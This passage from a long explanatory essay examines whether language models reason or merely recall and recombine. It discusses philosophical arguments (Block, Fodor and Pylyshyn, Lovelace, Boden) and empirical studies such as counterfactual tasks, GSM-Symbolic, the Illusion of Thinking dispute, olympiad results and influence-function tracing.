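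A record of correct answers is enough to establish multi-step success, but showing that a system follows a valid procedure takes evidence about what happens inside it. A model's written working helps, but a model can reach an answer one way and then write out a textbook derivation. With small networks, researchers can sometimes examine the computation directly. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this in 2023 with a network trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) recounts that the network first memorized its examples, then learned a general algorithm, and finally discarded what it had memorized. The algorithm treated each number as a rotation around a circle and combined the rotations. Tracing how a commercial model solves a difficult problem is much harder, because the model is vastly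 larger and does many things at once.

The best test of understanding is a case where the reason behind a rule still applies but the rule itself has to change. Every power of eight is one more than a multiple of 7, so in base eight, adding a number's digits tests for divisibility by 7. The same test fails in decimal notation, since the digits of 25 add up to 7 but 25 is not divisible by 7. A student who knew only the shortcut could easily get both cases wrong. Researchers look for similar failures in language models by altering familiar problems. A model's explanation in words is weaker evidence of understanding, because many textbooks explain this shortcut and the model may have been trained on them.

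A pocket calculator follows valid procedures without understanding them, and so do many adults when they do long division. Calculators therefore already meet, within a narrow range, a definition of AGI that requires only following valid procedures, but requiring understanding as well might exclude much of what people do competently every day.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no record of behavior, however good, can guarantee that a system is intelligent. He was criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so Block first revised the test to define intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, in his view,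 no intelligence.

The machine works because a person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagined a large, well-funded team of programmers listing every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and it can continue this way for the whole hour.

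Block thought that such a machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. He compared it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but only by copying each one's moves against the other. Chollet made a similar point about chess programs, whose skill he credited to their programmers. Block's example goes further because no question that fits into the hour would expose his machine, whereas a tester can expose an ordinary chess program by asking it to do something else.

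Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. The doctrine doesn't require a machine to think as people do. He imagined Martians who behave like us but whose minds work very differently, and he considered it chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. His argument rules out only certain kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies. He admitted that he could not say much about the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, beyond suggesting that it might involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving. His argument therefore supports a clause about process in the definition of AGI, but doesn't provide a way to apply that clause.

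Some philosophers reject the example. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* says it is not obvious that the machine has no intelligence at all. The machine processes information, though inefficiently, and someone might reasonably credit it with some intelligence because of that processing and the resulting behavior.

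### How large the table would have to be

A more practical reply is that nobody could build the table. Block anticipated this. He started from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word English sentences, supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation, which gives 10^1500 possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim.

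Someone testing a real system, unlike someone analyzing a concept, can use physical limits. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) calculated how long a conversation a table could sustain. He assumed that speech carries about 17 bits of information per second, so each additional second multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. He also assumed, very generously, that every Planck volume, a region about 10^−35 meters across, can store one bit. A table filling the universe could then sustain about 37 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times older, and so ten times wider in his calculation, the table could sustain only 0.6 seconds more.

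Such a table would also be too large to retrieve answers from in time, because no signal travels faster than light. This reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. At a more realistic storage density of one terabit per cubic centimeter, a machine with a radius of one mile would last less than six seconds. Shieber grants that passing a Turing test does not logically entail intelligence, but he argues that the test can still reveal the further conditions that intelligence requires.

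The same reasoning applies to any set of problems too large to store. Suppose a system has memorized the answers to 90% of the possible questions of some kind and always fails on the rest. If a tester picks 100 questions at random from the whole set, the chance that the system gets them all right is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. With twelve-digit sums, even a few correct answers to randomly chosen questions are strong evidence of a general procedure. The tester must choose from the whole set, because a table of answers to common questions would do very well on a test made of them.

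In one of two further replies, Block suggested that a builder who wanted only ordinary human performance might combine a fairly small table with a bag of tricks, like those of a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning the user's remarks into questions. The size argument does not rule out such hybrids, and a large language model could be one, with memorized answers for common questions and rough rules of thumb for many others. Randomly chosen, unfamiliar questions would reveal the hybrid if its tricks were poor. If the tricks were good enough to work everywhere, these questions would not reveal it, and it would be hard to explain why they were only tricks.

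In his other reply, Block described a computer that predicts what a particular person would type by calculating the movements of every particle in that person's body. It needs no enormous table, since it solves the same equations over and over. Block thought that it arguably would not be intelligent either, because it calculates the paths of particles in order to imitate someone doing philosophy. Fewer people are likely to agree with him about this machine than about the table, since the machine reproduces everything that happens in the person's brain. But if Block is right, even a compact and fully general procedure isn't enough for intelligence.

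Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, propose treating Block's table as the null hypothesis for language models, meaning the dull explanation that researchers should try to refute. They take it seriously because networks can memorize the answers to millions of examples that researchers labelled at random, where no principle connects question and answer. But they conclude that language models are more than lookup tables, because the models can also blend patterns from their training data flexibly enough to produce new outputs.

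### Parts and operations

Critics use "recombination" to mean blending patterns, so this conclusion does not settle the dispute. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that the "stochastic parrot" description may only describe the task of predicting likely continuations, which leaves open how a model does it, or it may claim that the model draws its outputs from a lookup table learned in training. The second claim could be false. A multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12, for example, cannot give the answer to 13 × 12, so a model that reliably goes beyond its examples must be using more than a table.

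A critic who calls an output a recombination has to say what counts as a part and which operations are permitted. The output is then a recombination if someone can build it from those parts with those operations. Which outputs qualify depends heavily on these choices.

| Parts | Permitted operations | What counts as recombination |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Put in any order | Every possible text |
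| Passages of twenty words or more | Copy and join | Patchwork of existing texts |
| Solved problems | Change the names and numbers | A familiar exercise with new figures |
| Axioms and rules of inference | Apply in any order | Every formal proof |

The charge that a language model only recombines its training data is substantive if the parts are long passages, and someone with the data could check it. If the parts are solved problems, the charge describes what many critics suspect of language models, and researchers can test it by altering the problems.

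Formal proofs show most clearly that recombination need not exclude reasoning. Each step must follow from earlier lines by one of a short list of rules, so the proof of even a great theorem is a rearrangement of familiar parts. Finding the proof takes reasoning, because the mathematician has to choose which steps to take. If 20 steps are possible at each point and the proof has 30 steps, there are about 10^39 sequences to choose from, nearly all of them useless. Two systems that use the same rules can differ enormously in how well they choose.

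### When combining parts was the mark of thought

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn treated the ability to combine known parts in new ways as a basic feature of thought. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and called this property systematicity. A tourist who has memorized a phrase book may know how to ask for the station but not for the bank, whereas a speaker of the language does not have such arbitrary gaps.

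Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that the mind applies rules to the way the parts fit together. Someone who has the parts "John", "loves" and "the girl", and the rule for joining them, can therefore think both that John loves the girl and that the girl loves John. They objected that the neural networks of the 1980s could not be relied on to recombine parts in this way, because nothing in their design prevented a network from representing the first thought and not the second. If a network did turn out to be systematic, they argued, it would probably be because it implemented a system of symbols and rules. Today's critics object instead that networks only recombine.

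Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this complaint in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They invented a small language whose words stood for colored circles or for operations on them. For example, "dax" meant a red circle and "dax fep" meant three red circles. Participants saw "zup", a yellow circle, only on its own, and then had to work out phrases such as "zup fep", three yellow circles. After 14 examples, the 25 participants' answers matched the rules exactly about 81% of the time.

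Lake and Baroni trained a neural network on 100,000 small tasks of this kind, changing the grammar each time. The network couldn't rely on what "fep" had meant in an earlier task and had to work out the meaning from the new examples. It did about as well as people on the task and made similar mistakes, though Lake and Baroni had included humanlike mistakes in its training. In separate tests, it failed when the answers were longer than those it had practised or when sentences had unfamiliar structures.

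The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since the network was tiny compared with current language models. It showed that an ordinary kind of network can learn to combine parts systematically if its training requires it. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that the network had learned to implement symbols and rules, so the result does not refute them. It is a problem for anyone who treats recombination as the opposite of reasoning, because "three yellow circles" recombines a known color and a known operation, and working it out from the examples also means following a valid procedure. The format was not novel by the developer-aware standard, though, because the network had practised the same kind of task 100,000 times.

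### Lovelace, Turing and the designers' explanations

Ada Lovelace raised an older objection in 1843. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had no pretensions to "*originate* anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. If so, anything new in its output would come from the people who programmed it.

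In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing asked whether people ever do anything really new, since a person's original work may only grow from a seed that teachers planted or follow from well-known general principles. He also reported that machines often surprised him. Someone may object that he was surprised only because he had failed to work out what the machine would do. Turing thought this objection assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences, but a person can know every rule in a program and still learn something from running it.

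According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci accepted in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001) that computers can surprise their programmers by doing things they did not intend, for instance because of carelessness or hardware errors, but denied that this amounts to originating anything. The encyclopedia's reply is that people originate something in nearly every conversation, by producing new sentences that suit the circumstances, and that whether computers can do so is an open question. By that undemanding standard, originating a sentence is a kind of recombination.

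Bringsjord and colleagues proposed the Lovelace Test instead. According to Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, a machine passes if it produces an output by a process it can repeat, not through a hardware fault, and neither its designer nor anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it did so.

Whether a machine passes depends on what counts as explaining its output. Riedl reports the criticism that no machine could pass, because anyone able to build the machine could explain its output with enough time. The designer of a learning system, for example, could work out which data led to the output. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020), however, describes models that learn without supervision as closer to passing, because their outputs do not come from an expert. It adds the condition that the system must distinguish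 itself from its creator and claim the idea as its own.

Both views are understandable, because the result depends on what counts as an explanation. If an account of the network's design and training is enough, the engineers can explain everything a language model writes, so the model fails. If they must trace how billions of parameters led to one particular sentence, they can explain very little, and the model passes with almost everything it writes, including its mistakes. An unchanged model could also pass one year and fail the next because researchers had developed better tools for looking inside it. The test therefore measures the designers' knowledge at least as much as it measures the machine, and using it as a test for AGI would reward developers for understanding their systems badly.

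Riedl's own version avoids this by ignoring explanations. An evaluator asks for something of a chosen type, such as a story, and sets conditions it must meet. His example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rejects any request that would be unrealistic for an average person. The evaluator adds one condition at a time until the machine fails, and its score is based on the average point of failure across evaluators. Riedl set no score at which a machine would count as intelligent.

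In 2014 Riedl knew of no story-writing program that could pass his test, but chatbots can now easily write stories like his example. The evaluator's conditions make it unlikely that a suitable story already exists, so a machine cannot pass by copying one. But girls, aliens and talking cats are all familiar, and the machine only has to combine them sensibly. Riedl designed the test to reward recombination, which he counts as a sign of intelligence.

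### Changing the space of ideas

In *The Creative Mind*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden offered a way to separate such cases from more demanding ones by distinguishing three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as Riedl's story does and as poets do when they compare one thing to another. Exploratory creativity finds something nobody had noticed within an established style or set of rules, which Boden called a conceptual space. For example, a composer might write a new fugue by the usual rules. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.

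Geometry provides an example of a transformation. For two thousand years, mathematicians explored what followed from Euclid's axioms, one of which implies that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point outside it. In the nineteenth century, some mathematicians replaced that axiom and obtained consistent geometries with many parallels through such a point. Correct deduction from Euclid's axioms could not have produced these results, because they contradict one of the axioms.

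In the strongest version of the contrast between reasoning and recombination, combining parts and applying rules can both be reasoning, but general intelligence also requires the ability to change the parts or the rules when they are inadequate. Evidence could support or undermine this claim, unlike the complaint that a model only rearranges words. Scientific discoveries by AI systems are an obvious place to look for such evidence.

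However, whether a change counts as a transformation depends on how one describes the space. Geraint Wiggins, a researcher on computational creativity, argued in 2006 that transforming a conceptual space amounts to exploring a larger one, whose points are themselves conceptual spaces. For example, replacing Euclid's axiom is impossible within Euclidean geometry but is an ordinary move in a space of lists of axioms. As with similarity, anyone who wants to require transformation must therefore describe the space, and specify which changes to it were already familiar, before seeing the result.

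A transformation also has to be worth making. A program that deleted axioms at random would constantly change the space of geometry, but most of the results would be contradictory or dull. The nineteenth-century mathematicians who altered a rule also worked out what followed and recognized that the results were interesting. Boden likewise required creative ideas to be valuable as well as new and surprising, though Riedl notes that it is unclear how to measure any of the three.

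### Whether people recombine too

Defenders of language models often answer that people also recombine what they have learned. According to Notes from the Circus, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this answer four days after ChatGPT's release in 2022, when he wrote "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Turing made the same point more carefully in his remark about seeds that teachers plant. Millière and Buckner note that many empiricist philosophers have also defended a version of it, arguing that flexibly copying abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of creativity and rational decisions.

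If people both recombine and reason, then the fact that a system recombines doesn't show that it doesn't reason. But it doesn't follow that language models reason as people do, because two systems that recombine can still differ in the size of the parts they combine, the operations they use and how well they choose. For example, a student who assembles an essay from copied paragraphs and one who assembles it from ideas in the same books are both recombining, but teachers have good reason to grade them differently.

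The retort is weaker against the version based on transformation. Language models learn from a human record that contains many changes to the space of ideas, such as the introduction of zero, negative numbers and non-Euclidean geometry. People made these changes with no earlier text describing them, so human thought as a whole can do more than rearrange a fixed stock of ideas. The comparison is unequal, however, because it sets one model against the combined work of many generations. Most people learn about negative numbers from a teacher and never transform a field of knowledge.

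Boden distinguishes ideas that are new in history from ideas that are new to the person who has them, which reduces this difficulty. A child who works out on her own that there must be numbers below zero has changed her space of ideas, even though mathematicians made the same change long ago. Many more people can meet this personal standard than the historical one, but it is hard to apply to a language model, because the model's training data usually describes the change already. A tester would have to withhold the idea from the training data, or find a problem that requires a new one.

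## Tests that separate reasoning from recall

A model can reach a correct answer by reasoning, which can include combining familiar parts, or by repeating an answer it remembers. The answer alone does not show which, so researchers change a familiar problem to see whether the model still solves it, set problems written after its training ended, or trace its answers to the training documents that made them more likely.

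### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when its total reaches nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62 in base nine, we start with 7 + 2, which makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which again makes nine, so the answer is 100. (In decimal, this is 25 + 56 = 81.) A model that has learned column addition as a general method only has to carry at nine to get this answer, while a model that recites decimal sums will answer 89, which is not a base-nine number because it contains a 9.

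Wu, Qiu and colleagues built 11 tests on this principle in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). Each test keeps the reasoning procedure of a familiar task but changes one of the task's conditions. Because a model could fail only because it missed the change, they also asked it a much easier question about the change, such as which number follows a given one in base nine. The table shows some of their results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 when told to think step by step.

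| Task | Change | Usual version | Changed version | Easier question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a program prints | Lists start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops trade places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Find the missing card in the game SET | One rule inverted | 100% | 61% | 96% |
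| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises defy common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

GPT-4 usually understood the change but still did much worse. In chess it did little better than guessing, which would get half the answers right. Its scores in other number bases suggest that practice made the difference. It got 60.2% in base eight and 74.0% in base sixteen, both of which programmers use. It got only 38.6% in base nine and 56.5% in base eleven, although those bases are closer to ten.

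The same experiment also produced evidence against pure recitation. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's score in base nine rose to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base ten. There are 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base nine, so the examples could not have supplied most of the answers and must have helped GPT-4 apply a procedure. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, to varying degrees.

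Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on longer sums. Its score fell from 98.2% with two-digit numbers to 83.4% with four-digit numbers in base ten, and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base nine. They took the slower decline in base ten as a sign of memorization, because a remembered answer is no harder to produce when the numbers are longer. This is doubtful for four-digit numbers, since there are 81 million ordered pairs of them. The score would also decline slowly if GPT-4 used a well-practised procedure and made few errors per column.

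These scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Repeating the test now would not provide much better evidence, because developers can train models on computer-generated base-nine sums, as they can on grid puzzles. Even in 2023, the changed tasks were not entirely new. Base nine is an old idea, and people play a chess variant with rearranged pieces, so Wu and colleagues thought the drop might be larger under conditions that were completely new to the models.

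### New numbers and irrelevant details

A smaller change keeps all the rules and alters only the details. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) makes this change to GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems. The paper defines logical reasoning as taking logical steps toward a "novel" goal, to distinguish it from repeating steps seen before.

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times. In one example, a 60-minute call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the total is $6 + $25 = $31. In a harder version, the price also falls to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which makes the total $24. A third version keeps that change and adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which makes the total $18. The researchers also wrote versions with an extra remark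 that does not affect the answer.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The effect of new names and numbers is the weakest of these results. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was toward the high end of the range of scores on the new versions, as would happen if the original problems had leaked into the training data. But o1-preview's score dropped by only about three percentage points, and GPT-4o's hardly dropped at all. Ivanova and colleagues object that the statistical test was unsuitable. Mirzadeh and colleagues disagree, but concede that the drops would not be statistically significant under their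 critics' assumptions.

The irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another, the total at current prices was $291, but the problem mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before. OpenAI's o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

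Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models turned phrases into operations because similar phrases had called for those operations in training. This explains the kiwi problem well, but other problems are less clear. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a person might reasonably think it mattered, since school problems rarely include irrelevant details.

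Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5, a small model, on 10,000 problems with one added condition. It became slightly better at such problems but worse at problems with two added conditions. However, o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, did as well with two added conditions as with none. So even in 2024, not every language model lost accuracy as problems grew longer.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

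The following year, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this kind of reasoning model on increasingly long versions of four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi (*The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, but the method stays the same.

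Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves. At around eight disks, or 255 moves, the models' accuracy fell toward zero. They also began to write less reasoning as the puzzle neared this size, although they usually had plenty of room to write more. Including a complete algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

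*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that some solutions were too long to write down. It estimated 10 tokens per move, after correcting a first version that claimed to use 5. At that rate, the solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so no model could have listed the moves for 13 disks within the limit of 64,000. A model could reach the limit sooner if it repeated all its earlier moves at every step, which would take about 20,000 tokens for six disks and 81,000 for seven.

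But the puzzle didn't require such repetition. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move at about move 50, long before a plain list of moves would have reached the output limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had models solve the puzzle in smaller stages and found that they still went wrong at around eight disks. Output limits therefore explain the failures on the longest puzzles but not the whole collapse.

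The collapse may also look more dramatic than it was, because a single wrong move failed the whole attempt. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete five disks in 73% of attempts, eight disks in 8%, and ten disks about once in 29,000. A small, constant error rate can therefore produce a sudden fall in the score. It would not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12.

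*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* points out a more serious flaw in another of the puzzles, River Crossing: the Apple experiments included versions that cannot be solved. In the puzzle, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. When the paper tested only solvable versions, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Large numbers are easy if the boat holds four, because two pairs can repeatedly cross and send one pair back with the boat.

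The flaw does not affect the smaller River Crossing puzzles. Three pairs can cross in 11 moves with a boat for two, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, making an error as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that it had rarely seen larger versions of this puzzle on the web, where the Tower of Hanoi is common. That would be a sign of recall, but the model's reasoning on a still smaller version suggests another cause. It rejected several legal moves because it misapplied the rule about agents, then overlooked a real violation and called the solution perfect.

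The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test for telling reasoning from recall. The *Comment* asked models for a short program that prints the moves, and they did well on sizes that they had failed to solve move by move. But many programming textbooks contain this program, so a model could easily have memorized it. Writing out the moves is harder to do from memory, but it mainly tests whether a model can follow a known procedure for a long time without slipping. That is useful to know about a model, but a machine that cannot reason could pass the test, and a good mathematician might fail it when tired.

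### What a drop in accuracy can show

None of these experiments included people. Wu and colleagues expected people to do worse in an unfamiliar base when short of time, but to manage it given enough time to think and revise. This seems plausible, but without measuring it nobody can say how much of GPT-4's drop is specific to machines. If people with ample time scored 98% in base ten and 95% in base nine, a model that fell to 39% would clearly lack something they have. The model's drop would show only that practice helps if people fell to 39% too.

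A fair comparison also needs tasks of equal difficulty, and it is not obvious how to measure difficulty. If the digits are random, a column carries in 45% of cases in base ten and about 44% in base nine, ignoring carries from earlier columns. By this measure the two tasks are almost equally hard, but most adults know that 7 + 2 is 9 without working it out and would have to think to write it as 10 in base nine. Wu and colleagues accept that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist, and note that sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average.

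The kind of mistake a model makes can reveal more than the number of mistakes. A model that answers 89 to the base-nine sum has given the decimal answer, which looks like recitation. An answer of 90 doesn't look like recitation, because the model has carried correctly from the first column and only missed the carry from the second. The kiwi problem is similarly informative, because a solver that reacted to the phrase without considering its meaning would subtract five.

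### Problems written after training ended

A model can't remember the solution to a problem that did not exist when its developers collected its training data. Mathematics competitions are a good source of such problems because they produce new ones every year. Thousands of people also attempt the problems under exam conditions, and their scores help testers judge whether one year's problems were harder than another's.

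Shojaee and colleagues compared human and model results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which asks only for final answers. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was easier, but the models did worse. One explanation is that the models' training data included the 2024 problems. This evidence is only suggestive, because an exam that is easier for people may not be easier for a model, but it does include the human comparison that the altered problems lacked.

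A correct final answer can also come from a lucky guess or a faulty argument. The next stage of the American competition, the USA Mathematical Olympiad, requires full proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading reasoning models its six problems within hours of the problems' release in March 2025 and had experts grade the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points, and the other models earned less than 5%. Many of these models did very well on competitions like the AIME, which grade only final answers, so those scores had made their reasoning look better than it was.

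That gap has since closed. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) also has six problems that require proofs, each worth seven points. In 2024, a Google system earned a silver-medal score by solving four problems in two to three days. In July 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. OpenAI claimed the same score. IMO graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medalists mark its own.

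In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems, Celia and dots-note-3.0, had earned perfect scores in a maths contest for students, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. After the students had finished, the companies received the problems and had to submit their solutions within a time limit.

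Xiaohongshu said that the olympiad's organizers had graded its solutions. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic-language report *Two Chinese AI models solve the Mathematical Olympiad without error* (2026), the company also said that nobody had given the model hints, edited its answers or chosen among several solutions. Huawei claimed 42 points too, but neither newspaper names who graded its proofs. Both newspapers took the scores from the companies rather than from the organizers.

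The Straits Times also reports an informal trial by Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures. He gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and wrote on LinkedIn that all four had earned full marks. This is the weakest of the claims, since he ran the test himself and the problems were already public. Asharq Al-Awsat notes that Huawei and Xiaohongshu had not published enough detail about their own results for anyone to compare the size of their systems, the computing power they used or the number of attempts they made.

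These doubts are about how efficient the systems were and which of them did best. They hardly support the idea that the models remembered the answers, since the problems were new and the graded results from 2025 had already shown machines producing long, correct proofs. By the summer of 2026, it was very hard to defend the claim that language models can only repeat solutions they have seen.

### Fresh problems of a familiar type

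People can sometimes solve a new problem by recalling an old idea. In a classic puzzle, two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver has to determine whether 31 dominoes can cover the rest. They can't, because each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners have the same color. Suppose a contest in 2026 uses the same puzzle with a board of 2,026 rows and columns. That version may not appear in any earlier text, but anyone who remembers the coloring argument can solve it immediately.

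A setter could make a larger change and ask whether 21 straight tiles, each covering three squares, can cover an ordinary chessboard with one corner missing. Two colors no longer help, but coloring the diagonals with three colors shows that this is impossible too. A solver who knows only the domino puzzle has to adapt its main idea, while one who has read a good book on contest problems may already know the three-color argument. The date the problem was written therefore doesn't show whether a solver adapted an idea or recalled the argument.

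A model cannot have memorized a fresh problem, but it may have memorized others of the same type. By Chollet's developer-aware standard, an olympiad is even less novel, because developers know in advance that it will have six problems and which branches of mathematics they will cover. They can also train a model on decades of past papers. Human contestants prepare in much the same way, which makes the comparison with them fairer but does not make the problems more novel.

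Problems also become contaminated once their solutions are online, so laboratories need new ones for each generation of models. A model that can search the web may find the solutions during the test. *Proof or Bluff?* reduced this risk by testing models within hours of the problems' release, when few solutions were online.

### Tracing answers to training documents

The most direct way to look for recall is to ask which training documents made a model give a particular answer. Removing one document and training the model again would show its effect, but nobody can afford to do this millions of times. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They ask how much more likely an answer *a* would become if a document *z* counted slightly more in training:

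influence of *z* on *a* = ∇log p(*a*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(*z*).

Here ∇log p(*a*) is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, giving the direction to move them to make the answer more likely. The document's list does the same for its text. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises as the parameters move. Without H, the formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

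Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the document's list is (2, 1). If the list for one answer is (1, 1), the influence is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so training harder on the document would make that answer more likely. If the list for another answer is (1, −2), the influence is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0, so the document has no effect on that answer. For a model with seven billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

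*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) applied this method to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from their pretraining data. It compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of the line through two points. For the points (1, 2) and (4, 11), the slope is (11 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 3. If the models recalled this answer, the most influential documents should contain these points or state the result.

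For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from question to question. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer or the results of the intermediate steps, but they often showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code. A document that influenced one question about finding a slope also tended to have a similar influence on other slope questions. We would expect this if the models had learned a method for finding slopes and used it repeatedly.

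The method has limits. The sample was a small part of the models' training data, so documents with the answers may have existed outside it, although this is less of a concern because the same sample contained many of the answers to the factual questions. Influence functions also estimate the effect of a slight change in training, which may differ from the effect of removing a document. The result may not apply to olympiad proofs, since the mathematics tested was very simple, or to models that have had extensive reinforcement learning.

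In a later experiment, *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained language models first on abstract, structured data without ordinary meaning, and then on text, computer code or mathematics. These models learned the ordinary material better than models that skipped the first stage. Because the abstract data contained no facts about the world, the benefit could not have come from answers memorized in that stage. It had to come from something more general, such as ways of handling structured information. This supports the idea that models can carry procedures from one kind of material to another, though it does not show which procedures they use to solve a particular problem.

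### Learned procedures

The models studied by Ruis and colleagues seem to have learned methods for answering slope questions from documents that demonstrated them, and then applied those methods to new numbers. A student who learns about slopes from a textbook does the same, and few teachers would say that the student had merely recalled the answer to a new exercise. The findings fit neither recall, in which case documents containing the answers should have mattered most, nor reasoning from nothing, in which case no particular documents should have mattered much.

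This is recombination if the parts are methods, but not if they are answers. A definition that rules out recombining methods would exclude most of what people do in mathematics lessons and much of what engineers and accountants do at work.

Tracing also does not show how general a learned procedure is. A model that learned addition from documents demonstrating it may have learned only to carry at ten. Its influential documents could look the same as those of a model that has learned to carry in any base. Both models would give the same answers to every decimal sum, so a tester would have to change the base to tell them apart.

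## Insight and discovery as a test

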